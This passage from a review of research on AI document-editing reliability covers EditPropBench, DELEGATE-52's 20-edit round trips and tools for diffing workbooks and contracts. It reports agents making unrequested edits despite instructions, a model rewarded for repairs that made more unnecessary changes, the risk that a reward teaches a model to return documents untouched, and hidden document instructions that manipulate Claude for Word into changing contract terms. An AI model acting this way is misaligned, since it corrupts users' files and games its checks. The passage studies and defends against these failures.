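The links themselves seem to help. Consistency was 63.5% with containment links alone, and it rose with each kind of link that Wang and colleagues added. LEDGER did worst at reorganising sections, with a consistency of 54%.

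The size of the overall improvement is less certain, because some of the numbers are inconsistent. LEDGER's overall pass rate is higher than its rate on any single criterion, even though a case must pass every criterion to pass overall. The paper also reports that the full-document method used an average of 1,822 tokens per edit, although even the shortest documents have 5,000. Wang and colleagues may have calculated these figures on different sets of cases, but they don't explain the discrepancies.

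EditPropBench also reports no separate score for untouched text. An unintended change can lower the score for edit quality, but so can poor style, factual errors or a failure to follow the instruction. For 200 cases, a language model compared the edits with ones made by people. According to the paper's description of its methods, every system returned only the targeted section, so the rest of the document would have stayed unchanged even if the model was careless. The results therefore don't show how often LEDGER leads a model to rewrite a linked paragraph that was already correct.

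LEDGER might also miss the sentences that make EditPropBench hard. To test for a dependency, LEDGER has a model judge whether a passage would still make sense if an earlier one were removed. "A few hundred items" makes sense without the sentence that gives the count, so it might get no dependency link. LEDGER also looks for dependencies mainly among passages that are close together, while a remark about sample size may be many pages from the description of the data. A similarity link could still connect them, but similarity links have the lowest priority. Running LEDGER on EditPropBench would show how often it misses such sentences.

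### Does finding more consequences cause more damage?

The most direct evidence comes from structured data. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested six models on records such as invoices and travel plans, counting missed updates and unnecessary edits separately. In one case, a trip starts three days later than planned. The flights and hotel dates must also change because the user defined them relative to the start, while unrelated details must stay the same.

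With a single attempt and all the available context, the models got between 68.3% and 93.0% of the 120 test records exactly right. Most of their errors were missed updates. Kikuta then had each model make five attempts and combined them in different ways. Accepting a change if any attempt proposed it caused many unnecessary edits. Requiring all five to agree removed nearly all of these, but it also removed so many correct updates that the share of perfect records fell by 13 to 21 percentage points.

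Using a fixed rule to decide which of a model's proposed changes to accept therefore involves a trade-off. Choosing better among the same kind of proposals can partly avoid it. When the model generated four complete versions and picked one, it missed fewer updates and the share of perfect records rose by 3 to 13 percentage points, but it didn't make fewer unnecessary edits.

These records have definite right answers, such as the date three days after May 17. Prose often doesn't, and people can disagree about whether 80 documents are "neither tiny nor sprawling". Because such doubtful cases are more common in prose, unnecessary edits could be a bigger problem there when a model tries to catch every possible consequence of a change.

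Grammar correction is a closer comparison. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes the same choice between cautious models, which make fewer corrections, and models that catch more errors but may also change correct text. Similarly, in *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that giving an agent too broad a permission to edit lets collateral changes through, while too narrow a permission prevents the requested edit.

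Training a model only to raise its Edit-Ripple Adherence would reward just the updates, and might lead it to make more unnecessary changes to prose. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct code repairs got better at repairing code but also made more unnecessary changes as training went on. A penalty for excess changes, like the one in *When Models Edit Too Much*, would be worth trying here too.

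If the same model propagates changes better simply by editing more freely, it will therefore probably make more collateral changes too, but a better model could improve on both. The size of this tradeoff in prose is still unknown. Publishing the Collateral Damage Rate for each model and method in EditPropBench would help considerably in measuring it.

Missed updates are also easier to find than unrequested changes. If a paper reports 80 documents on one page and "a few hundred items" on another, a careful reader can notice the contradiction. But if an agent deletes "may" from an unrelated claim, the sentence still reads well and nothing else in the paper contradicts it.

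## DELEGATE-52: damage over twenty successive edits

The benchmarks so far mostly give an agent an undamaged file and one request. People often return to the same document many times, and any damage they overlook remains for the next edit. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that puts documents through 20 successive edits. By the end, the three best of 19 models had lost or damaged about 25% of the content on average.

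The edits reorganised or converted whole documents, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of the damage from twenty small corrections. The study is more useful for showing how damage builds up and what kind of damage occurs.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the test documents is a plain-text accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, it then merges those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger.

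Laban and colleagues call this pair of edits a *round trip*. If s is the original document, the model M follows a forward instruction x→ and then a backward instruction x←:

- t = M(s; x→), the ledger split into files
- ŝ = M(t; x←), the ledger merged again

The score, sim(s, ŝ), measures how similar the returned document is to the original, from 0 to 1 (0% to 100%).

Nobody has to prepare a correct version of the split ledger, because the result of the whole round trip can be checked against the original. This let Laban and colleagues cover 52 kinds of document, including computer code, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and descriptions of crystals. They collected 310 real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and wrote five to ten pairs of instructions for each.

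A *relay* is ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. After splitting and merging the ledger, the model might convert its amounts to euros or the file to CSV, and back. Each round trip starts with the previous one's output, so a taxi fare lost in the merge will be missing from every later version. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the relay uses every pair, then repeats them in a different order.

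The instructions have to be reversible without losing information. For example, sorting a document's sections would normally destroy their original order, so the model also has to record that order in a separate file. None of the instructions mention that the edit will be reversed later.

A round trip can't show which of its two edits caused the damage. The missing taxi fare might never have reached the category files, or the model might have dropped it while merging them. A poor forward edit can also go unnoticed if it is easy to reverse. In the extreme case, a model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would score 100%.

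Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits to check whether models were getting high scores by doing nothing. This was not common, since the editing model had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse than complete ones, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

### Scoring the contents instead of the characters

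A separate program for each kind of document parses the edited text into its parts and compares them with the parts of the original. This allows for changes in formatting that leave the content intact, such as different spacing in a ledger that still contains the same accounts.

The published example is a recipe, in which the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not affect the score.

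The programs also had to lower the score enough when content was missing. When Laban and colleagues removed K of a document's N parts, the score had to be no higher than 1 − K/N. A ledger that lost 10 of its 100 transactions could score at most 90%. The headline figure of 25% is an average of such weighted scores, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

This was a lot of work, and Laban and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could replace it. They couldn't. When the two versions were of similar length, GPT 5.4's ratings of how well they matched had a correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers' scores. Language models tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked much like the originals. (The comparison treats the parsers as correct, although they must make some mistakes of their own.)

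### Results for 19 models

Every model damaged its documents more as the relay went on. The table shows the share of content preserved by six of the 19 models. The last column, explained below, gives the calculated share that would have remained if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, with steady compounding |
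|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 0.1% |

The top three models account for the figure of 25%. Averaged over all 19 models, about half of the content was lost or damaged.

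Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for unsupervised work on a kind of document if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only kind for which most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it for only 11 of the 52 kinds.

Other structured documents also tended to survive better than prose. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97.3%, while everyday documents such as recipes and calendars averaged 89.9%. Documents with many repeated phrases did slightly better than others, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes copying harder, but they used long runs of nearly identical symbols. A file that repeats its field names on every line gives a model useful structure without making the lines hard to tell apart.

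A short test would have been a poor guide to how some models performed over the full relay. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi was nearly 16 points ahead by the end.

### Why the damage slows down

GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. If each round trip had preserved 94.3% of what remained, the final score would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%. The damage therefore accumulated more slowly than it would have at a constant rate. The score fell 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the last.

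Repeated tasks are part of the reason. In another experiment, Laban and colleagues used the same pair of instructions ten times in a relay. GPT 5.4's score fell from 94.0% after the first round trip to 87.1% after the tenth. On the same documents, a relay with varied instructions ended at 66.9%. The other three models tested also showed a gap of roughly 20 points. Once a model has converted a ledger to euros and back, repeating the conversion apparently adds little new damage, while a different task, such as splitting the ledger by category, can introduce new errors.

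In the main experiment, later round trips often repeated earlier tasks, which would have slowed the decline in scores. Laban and colleagues therefore suspect that relays with ten or more different tasks would have ended with even lower scores. That seems likely, but they haven't run such relays.

Some documents also seem to be much more fragile than others. GPT 5.4 lost at least 10 points in the first round trip in 13.9% of its relays. If every round trip had carried the same risk, about 78% of the relays would have had such a loss by the end, but only 55.2% did. The fragile documents were probably damaged early, and the rest were less likely to have such a loss in later rounds, though repeated tasks would produce the same pattern.

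When Laban and colleagues extended the relays from 20 to 100 interactions for four GPT models, all four models' scores fell further, and GPT 5.4 finished at 58.7%. The longer relays repeated the same tasks, so the models were still making new mistakes on instructions they had already followed several times.

### A few large losses

In individual relays, many round trips returned the document almost intact, and then a single one would lose 10, 20 or 30 points. The averages make the damage look gradual.

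Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that loses at least 10 points. These failures accounted for 80.9% of GPT 5.4's total losses, 86.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and as much as 97% for the weakest model. The best models still made large errors, but in fewer relays and later. Gemini had at least one critical failure in 38.1% of its relays, Opus 4.6 in 49.7% and GPT 5.4 in 55.2%.

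GPT 5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per relay to critical failures and 6.3 points to smaller ones. Only 55.2% of the relays had a critical failure, so those relays must have lost an average of about 48 points each to such failures. A user who delegated 20 edits of this kind would therefore probably get back a document that was either mostly sound or badly broken, rather than one with a quarter of its content damaged.

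The best systems corrupted an average of 25% of content. IT Brew's *can you block the breach* reported this as a frequency, saying that they corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time". Critical failures were more common than that, occurring in between 38% and 55% of these models' relays.

GPT 5.4's score drops totalled 32.7 points per relay, but its average score fell by only 28.5, so scores must sometimes have risen again. A later edit may have repaired a formatting error that had kept the parser from reading part of the file. If so, some of the critical failures were less serious than they looked. Laban and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

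A spot check is more likely to find large failures than small ones. If an edit has ruined 30 of a ledger's 100 transactions, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them at least 97% of the time. If it has ruined only one, the same sample will miss it nine times out of ten. This helps little when large failures are rare, because the user has to check after every edit to catch the one that caused the damage.

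### Missing entries and wrong entries

Laban and colleagues divided the damage into *deletion*, where content is missing, and *corruption*, where it is present but wrong. They did this by counting each document's main elements before and after a round trip. If n is the number of elements in the original, m the number in the returned document and s the score, then:

- coverage = m/n, with a maximum of 1
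- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − s

If an edited ledger keeps 95 of its 100 transactions and scores 0.75, its coverage is 0.95. Deletion then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.25 points lost, and corruption accounts for the other 0.20.

Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Better models evidently keep more of the document, and most of the damage they still do is to the content they keep.

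That is an improvement, but it leaves errors that are harder to see. A ledger that has lost a third of its transactions is visibly shorter, and its totals are probably wrong. Moving a taxi fare from Travel to Meals changes neither the number of transactions nor the total spending, so a user would have to compare that entry with the original to notice.

The counting method somewhat overstates corruption. If a model drops one of 100 transactions and duplicates another, the total is still 100, so the missing transaction counts as corruption instead of deletion. The results also cover only 38 of the 52 kinds of document, because the others have no element that makes sense to count.

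A second analysis found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type, and deletions made up 28% of them for Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT 4o. The two results are compatible if GPT 4o's deletions were not much more frequent than its other errors but removed far more content each time.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length by removing entries from five documents of about 10,000 tokens, including an accounting file, to make shorter versions. GPT 5.4 then followed the same instructions on every version.

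| Length of document | Preserved after 2 interactions | Preserved after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Much of that increase would be expected if longer documents lose more on every trip. The 10,000-token documents lost nearly four times as much as the shortest ones in the first round trip, and nearly five times as much over all ten.

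More surprisingly, the longer documents lost a larger *share* of their content. If a model miscopied each token with the same small probability, a longer document would contain more errors, but the proportion of damaged content would stay the same. So length itself seems to make the task harder. The model has to keep track of far more when it sorts or splits 500 transactions than when it does the same with 50.

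There were only five documents at each length, so the scores at individual steps are unreliable. After one round trip, for example, the 6,000-token versions scored 98.7%, higher than the 1,000-token versions. The trend over the whole relay is much clearer.

Giving the model related documents it didn't need also increased the damage. The main experiment included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of them, such as a chart of accounts and an expense reimbursement policy for the Hack Club ledger. Without these extra documents, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%, so they accounted for roughly a fifth of its losses. Three other GPT models improved by 3 to 8 points.

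A single round trip would hardly have shown this effect, because removing the files raised GPT 5.4's first score by only 0.4 points. In practice, when an agent has to make many edits to a ledger, it is better not to load the expenses policy each time.

### A basic set of tools

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. To test whether tools would help, Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models commands to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. With a script, a model can edit a file without copying out most of the unchanged text.

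All four did worse, by an average of 6 points:

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Edits made only by running code | Edits made only by writing files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% | 49% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% | 81% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% | 75% |

Laban and colleagues offer two explanations. Models using tools called them about 8 to 12 times per edit and processed two to five times as much text, and models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. The tasks also required some understanding of the document, so a short script was rarely enough. To split the ledger by category, for example, the model has to decide what each expense was for. The models therefore often wrote the files out anyway, which risked the same copying errors.

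The table somewhat supports the second explanation. The two models that used code most often lost about 3 points with tools, while the two that mostly wrote files lost 8 or 9. But the models that used more code are also newer and better in general, and four models are too few to separate the two effects.

The first explanation fits GPT 5.4 less well. After the first round trip, it already scored 5 points lower with tools than without. Over the remaining nine, it lost 20.9 points with tools and 22.8 without. Each edit was a new session, so extra text should have lowered its score in every round trip. Something may have gone wrong with tools on the first attempt at certain tasks, but the published averages don't show what.

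Irrelevant files can't explain why the models did worse with tools than without them. With tools, the models at first saw only the files' names and could choose which to open. They opened at most about a fifth of the irrelevant ones, which gave them an advantage over the models without tools.

The larger problem is that the tools included no command for replacing one passage and leaving the rest of the file alone. A model could write a Python script to do that, but its ordinary command for changing a file overwrote the whole file. The experiment therefore mostly compared two ways of regenerating a document and provides little evidence about patch edits.

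A replacement command might not have helped much with the ledger, because splitting it by category moves every transaction. A command for moving lines between files would be more useful. A patch is much better suited to changing one clause, so these results don't rule out that tools help with small edits.

### What this means for a narrow edit

In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou describes the 25% as a proxy for cumulative drift, not a literal claim about the next delegated change. That reading is right, and applying the figure to narrow edits calls for further caution.

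Every DELEGATE-52 task must substantially transform the document, so changing the growth rate in one cell of a workbook would not qualify. That narrow edit should leave nearly everything else in the file unchanged, whereas splitting a ledger by category moves every transaction but should preserve its date and amount. DELEGATE-52 measures how much information survives a large edit, so its scores can't be compared with OfficeEditBench's rates, which measure the share of files with any damage outside the target.

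An average per edit doesn't help either. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two interactions, which implies about 97% per edit, but that figure is an average for restructuring an entire document.

Smaller edits would probably do less damage. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks with only one kind of operation, such as sorting, averaged 94.0%, compared with 82.6% for tasks that combined five. Splitting and merging files was among the hardest operations, and changing strings of text was among the easiest. Taken separately, the differences for each operation were statistically clear but very small. Even the easiest tasks covered much more of the document than correcting one clause would.

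The benchmark would miss some damage that matters in office work. All the documents are plain text, so there are no hidden sheets, styles or charts to lose. The parsers are also designed to ignore changes classed as cosmetic.

The round trip could work well for narrow edits. An agent could change the growth rate in the sales plan from 4.0% to 4.5% and, in a new session, change it back. The forecast and the note should then return to their original values, and nothing else should have changed at either step. Any remaining difference would be an error, and the tester wouldn't have to list the protected content in advance. The tester would still have to check the file after the first edit, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would pass. Twenty such edits to different cells would show whether small errors accumulate the way large ones do.

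### Microsoft's clarification and newer evidence

Microsoft Research published a clarification on May 15, 2026, in response to the attention the study received. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that was not meant to measure a model's general ability, task success or user satisfaction.

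The clarification doesn't withdraw any results. It reports that strong models lost 19% to 34% of content over 20 interactions, which matches the April scores of the five best models. For Python, Microsoft Research puts the average loss at less than 1%.

The clarification mainly adds that the experiment used a simplified set of tools, which should not be treated as representative of products built for particular kinds of work. Such products can check their own output, retrieve only the relevant files and keep a person involved, all of which could reduce the damage. This is a fair point about the experiment, and the April paper had already acknowledged that its tools were basic.

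The clarification includes no measurements of how much these safeguards help, though. Commercial products may well do better than the basic tools in DELEGATE-52, but the OfficeEditBench results show that they don't prevent all such damage.

The study also has no human results for comparison, so it is hard to know how demanding a score of 98% after 20 interactions is. Few people could retype a 5,000-token ledger 20 times without an error, but most would cut and paste the entries instead. An accountant using ordinary software might easily reach 98% on the ledger but struggle with sheet music.

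The April scores still seem to be the newest for DELEGATE-52, so 80.9% remains the best published result, but the best models now would probably score higher. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Stronger models have come out since then, but how much better they would do is unknown, particularly for agents with commands for small edits.

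Round trips might also help train better models. Laban and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for returning a document intact, since the original provides the correct answer without extra work. The reward would also have to depend on whether the model made the forward edit. Otherwise, the model could learn to leave the document unchanged, or to save a copy of the original and return it.

*DocOps*, a benchmark from July 2026, suggests that long tasks were still a problem for agents editing office files. It has 210 tasks in which agents edit documents in their native formats. Performance fell substantially when tasks required an agent to keep track of more steps or preserve more of a file's internal structure. Common failures included losing track of the state of the whole document. The tasks don't send a document through repeated round trips, so they can't update the 25% figure, but they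 test the kinds of structure that DELEGATE-52 leaves out.

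## Comparing the file before and after

In DELEGATE-52, errors stayed in the document from one edit to the next because nobody checked the file in between. A user can check it by keeping a copy of the original and comparing it with the version the agent returns. This comparison doesn't depend on how well the agent followed its instructions or described its work. The prompt in *SpreadsheetBench 2* included an instruction to "strictly avoid altering any cells that already contain values" unless told to, but Claude Opus 4.6 still flipped the sign of C90 in the Atlassian model. Comparing the files would have shown the new value.

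### Levels of comparison

A program can compare the raw bytes of two office files, or unzip both files and compare their XML parts. It can also read them into objects, such as cells and paragraphs, and compare the objects' properties. Or it can compare only the values that a user would see, or have a language model judge whether the meaning has changed. Every level produces false alarms and misses:

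| Level | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | Saving the file again without an edit changes a timestamp | The agent alters a second workbook that supplies figures to this one |
| XML parts | A style has a new ID, but every heading still uses the same style | An edit to the shared text list changes a label in Assumptions, but that sheet's own XML stays the same |
| Objects and properties | A library splits a paragraph into two runs with identical formatting | A hidden sheet becomes visible, but the program reads only cells |
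| Displayed values | A cell that shows today's date changes overnight | The agent replaces a formula with its current value |
| Meaning | A model judges an unchanged sentence to be damaged | A condition disappears from a sentence that still reads well |

A byte comparison can prove that two files are identical, so it can quickly confirm that the agent did not change the other files in a folder. It doesn't help with the file the agent had to edit, because that file will always differ.

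Wu and Wu did not settle whether renumbered style IDs caused WorkBuddy's five failed Word edits. Comparing the XML of the original and edited files could help answer this by showing whether the IDs had changed. Comparing each paragraph's style by name, as a check through Word's object model does, would then show whether the change mattered.

Displayed values can hide changes to formulas. For example, an agent apparently replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant, but the workbook still passed Wu and Wu's checks on its recalculated numbers and chart data.

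When models judged whether a document's meaning had changed, they raised false alarms in EditPropBench and missed damage in DELEGATE-52. It is therefore safer to find the differences with a program and use a model to explain them.

Comparing objects and properties is usually the best place to start, because it leaves out most storage details but still includes formulas. To remove most of the remaining differences caused by saving, a user could open and save the original in the software that the agent used, then compare the agent's file with that copy. However, this also hides real losses. If openpyxl deletes an arrow beside the forecast, the arrow is missing from both files and the comparison doesn't show the deletion. It is safer to compare the agent's file with the true original at least once.

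### Filtering the differences in the sales plan

Suppose the agent has changed the growth rate in the sales plan to 4.5% and updated the note. It has also rounded March's sales and typed a number over the formula in Forecast!B5, which calculates the monthly average. Finally, it has changed the number format of Assumptions!B7 so that the cell shows no decimals. The following procedure finds all three unrequested changes:

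1. Recalculate both versions, then read every cell into a table of location, formula, value and format.
2. List the cells that differ in any of these.
3. Remove the requested change.
4. Remove cells whose formula is the same and whose value moved only because an input moved.
5. Review what remains.

The recalculation in step 1 needs Excel or a similar program, because openpyxl doesn't calculate formulas. A script that uses openpyxl also has to load each file twice, once for the formulas and once for their stored results. Step 2 then produces this list:

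| Cell | Formula | Value | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuals!B4 (March) | None | 108,450 → 108,000 | Same |
| Assumptions!B7 | None | 0.04 → 0.045 | One decimal → no decimals |
| Forecast!A1 | None | "Assumes growth of 4.0%" → "Assumes growth of 4.5%" | Same |
| Forecast!B4 | Same | 1,248,000 → 1,253,530 | Same |
| Forecast!B5 | =B4/12 → none | 104,000 → 104,461 | Same |

Step 3 takes the new value in B7 off the list but keeps the cell's new number format on it. Taking the whole cell off the list would hide that the sheet now shows a growth rate of 5%, while the forecast uses 4.5%.

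Step 4 removes Forecast!B4 because its formula is the same and two of its inputs have changed. One of those inputs, March, is wrong, but it remains on the list as a separate entry. Forecast!B5 also stays because its formula has been replaced with the number 104,461. The formula would have given the same number, so someone comparing only values might have dismissed the change as a normal recalculation.

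That leaves the changes to March, the number format, the note and the monthly average for the user to review. Only the change to the note was necessary. The procedure couldn't exclude it from the review automatically because no formula connects the note to the growth rate.

The user can test whether a value changed only because of its inputs by typing the changed inputs into a copy of the original and recalculating. If Forecast!B4 then shows 1,253,530, as it does in the agent's version, the inputs explain the whole change. If the user types in only the approved changes, the forecast comes to 1,254,000. The difference of about 470 from the agent's version is the effect of rounding March.

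Spreadsheet Compare, a Microsoft program for comparing workbooks, uses colours to separate typed values from calculated ones. In the example in Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, somebody has replaced four provisional fourth-quarter figures with final ones, and ten cells differ. Four hold the new figures, and five hold totals that changed as a result. The tenth, F5, holds a total that had left out the fourth quarter until somebody corrected its formula. If the request had been only to enter the final figures, the procedure would remove nine of the ten cells from the list of differences and leave F5. The correction is right, but the user should know about it because it changes the total for a reason other than the new figures.

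A second table should cover everything that isn't a cell, including column widths, comments, named ranges, charts, shapes and whether each sheet is hidden. It needs little filtering. For example, changing a growth rate may change the figures stored behind a chart, but it shouldn't unhide a sheet.

### When rows move

The procedure so far matches cells by address, which fails as soon as the agent inserts a row. Suppose the agent adds a row above row 7 of Assumptions and writes the source of the new growth rate in column A. Everything from row 7 down moves by one:

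| Address | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B7 | 4.0% (growth rate) | Empty |
| B8 | 1.5% (price increase) | 4.5% (growth rate) |
| B9 | 25% (tax rate) | 1.5% (price increase) |
| B10 | Empty | 25% (tax rate) |

Matching cells by address reports four differences in column B, although the agent only added a row and changed one number. If there were 200 more assumptions further down the sheet, this method could report 200 more differences.

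Aligning the rows before comparing them solves this. A common method is to find the longest series of rows that appears in both versions in the same order. Here that series includes the price increase, the tax rate and everything above row 7. Any other row in the new version is either new or changed. The growth rate row is left over in both versions because its value differs, so the program pairs the two rows by their label in column A. It then reports one new row and one changed value.

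Formulas need the same treatment. If the agent inserts the row through Excel, Excel updates the reference in Forecast!B4, and comparing the text of the formula would give a false alarm.

The result is much worse with openpyxl, which leaves the formula pointing to the empty B7. The formula's text is unchanged but its input has changed, so step 4 would remove the most serious error in the workbook from the list. To avoid this, the program has to update the old formula's references to the new row numbers before comparing. The old row 7 is now row 8, so the formula should refer to B8, and one that still refers to B7 is wrong.

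Rows are harder to align when they repeat or change order. July and August both show 107,900, so if one is missing, the program can identify it only by the month's name. Sorting the months by sales would make most of them look deleted and reinserted, unless the program matches them by name. In a ledger with thousands of similar lines and no transaction numbers, some matches will be guesses.

### Tools for workbooks

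Excel can record changes as people make them. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, the Show Changes pane lists who changed what, where and when, along with the previous value. It covers the past 365 days, and users can filter it by sheet or range. MrExcel's *Excel 2024* (2024) explains that when one new input makes many formulas recalculate, Excel logs only the cell somebody edited. For the sales plan, this completes most of step 4.

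Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* says the pane leaves out formatting, edits to charts and shapes, PivotTable operations, filtering, and hiding cells or ranges. It also says that edits made through code or an add-in may lack their previous values, and that uploading or replacing the file can empty the pane. An agent that edits a downloaded copy with a script and uploads the result could therefore erase the list of changes that the user meant to check.

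A separate pane for changes not yet saved to the cloud has similar gaps. It also omits changes to cells in deleted rows or columns, according to Microsoft's *Get help with unsaved changes in Excel*.

Spreadsheet Compare works from two saved files, so it doesn't matter how the agent made its edits. It compares hidden sheets as well as visible ones, can check macros, and can export its results to a workbook for filtering. It is available only with Excel for Windows in enterprise plans and equivalent editions, according to Microsoft's *Compare two versions of a workbook by using Spreadsheet Compare*. The instructions don't mention charts or shapes, or whether the program reports that a hidden sheet has become visible.

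The program pairs worksheets from left to right. If it pairs them strictly by position, a new sheet at the front would make it compare Actuals with the wrong sheet, much as an inserted row makes it compare the wrong rows within a sheet.

Google Sheets has a version history for the whole spreadsheet and an edit history for each cell. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* warns that a cell's history may omit added or deleted rows and columns, format changes and changes made by formulas. The table shows how the two Excel tools and this cell history would handle the sales plan, going by their documentation:

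| Change | Show Changes | Spreadsheet Compare | Cell history in Google Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| March rounded | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Monthly average typed over its formula | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Growth rate shown without decimals | Not listed | Listed if the user selects Cell Format | Not listed |
| Arrow beside the forecast deleted | Not listed | Not documented | Not listed |

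The version history in Google Sheets covers more but takes more reading. Since September 2025, it has shown only the rows with changed cells unless the user asks for the rest, according to Google's *Understand changes more quickly with condensed version history in Sheets* (2025). Images and other embedded objects may not appear in this shorter view, so it is a poor way to check for missing ones.

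Google may also merge revisions, which could put the agent's edits in the same version as the user's own. A user can prevent this by naming a version just before giving the file to an agent. Google allows 15 named versions per spreadsheet and 40 per document. Restoring the old version after a bad edit clears the cell histories from before the restore, but making a copy of the old version doesn't.

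### Tools for contracts

Word's Compare command takes two documents and marks their differences as tracked changes in a third. If the agent changed the payment period in clause 7.2 and also shortened "thirty (30) days" in the termination clause, both edits would appear in the third document. Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option* explains that the user can display changes by word or by character and choose which kinds of changes to include.

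Microsoft's *Application.CompareDocuments Method (Word)* lists options including whether to compare formatting, capital letters, white space, tables, headers, footnotes, text boxes, fields and comments, all on by default. Turning some off shortens the result but can hide damage. For example, a comparison that ignores capitals would miss a change from "Supplier" to "supplier", which could turn a defined contract term into an ordinary word.

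Compare can miss a tracked change that the agent accepted, because Word accepts any tracked changes in the original before comparing. Suppose the buyer in a contract negotiation has proposed a longer warranty as a tracked change, and the agent accepts it while editing clause 7.2. Word then compares two versions that both contain the longer warranty as ordinary text, so the result shows no difference, even though the agent has agreed to a contract term.

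Track Changes avoids this comparison by recording edits as they happen. But according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*, a user can track everyone's changes or only their own, and tracking only their own could leave out edits by an agent that works under another account. The No Markup view also hides the marks. A separate setting, on by default, tracks formatting changes, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Track Changes Options*.

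A password can stop other people from turning off tracking in Word, but it doesn't help if the agent edits the file outside Word. A script that changes the file's XML creates tracked changes only if it writes the revision marks itself. A contract with no tracked changes may therefore still have been edited, and only a comparison with the original would show it.

### What agents record about their own edits

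Claude for Word can record its edits in the same system. In its tracked changes mode, the old text appears as a deletion and the new text as an insertion, and the user can accept or reject each one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, Claude can also work through a document's comments and reply to each with a note on what it changed. Tracked changes mode is optional, so a user who forgets to turn it on has to rely on Compare.

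Little record of the edits exists outside the document. Anthropic stores the conversation in the user's browser, and Claude for Word's activity doesn't appear in the Enterprise plan's audit logs. A colleague who opens the contract a month later may have only the tracked changes to show what was edited, and accepting those changes removes the marks.

Anthropic's Excel assistant adds highlights and comments to a workbook, and the user can also turn on a log. According to Anthropic's help page, the log is a sheet called "Claude Log" that lists the actions taken at each turn. These records also change the workbook, so a diff will show the highlights, the comments and the extra sheet, and somebody may have to remove them before the file goes to a client.

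An agent's own record is also weaker evidence than a comparison of the two files. A log of its actions may leave out changes that the software made when saving, such as dropping a shape. Anthropic also warns that instructions hidden in a document can manipulate Claude for Word into changing contract terms or financial figures, and advises users to open only documents they trust. If that happened, that agent's own account of its edits would be a poor way to detect the change.

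### Inspecting each step as it happens

Users can also inspect an agent's work before it is finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an Excel agent that pauses after each step that changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. A side panel explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask about the step or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one.

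The design came from a trial in which eight people used a simpler version to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. That version highlighted every changed cell, which participants found overwhelming when many cells changed. It also didn't show how the agent had calculated the values, and several participants wanted to see the formulas instead.

The main study had 16 participants aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with Pista and another with a baseline agent, in varying order. The baseline had none of Pista's special features. It changed the workbook directly and then summarised its changes. The tasks involved looking up prices, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates, and each had five scored parts.

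| Average per session | Pista | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts sent | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
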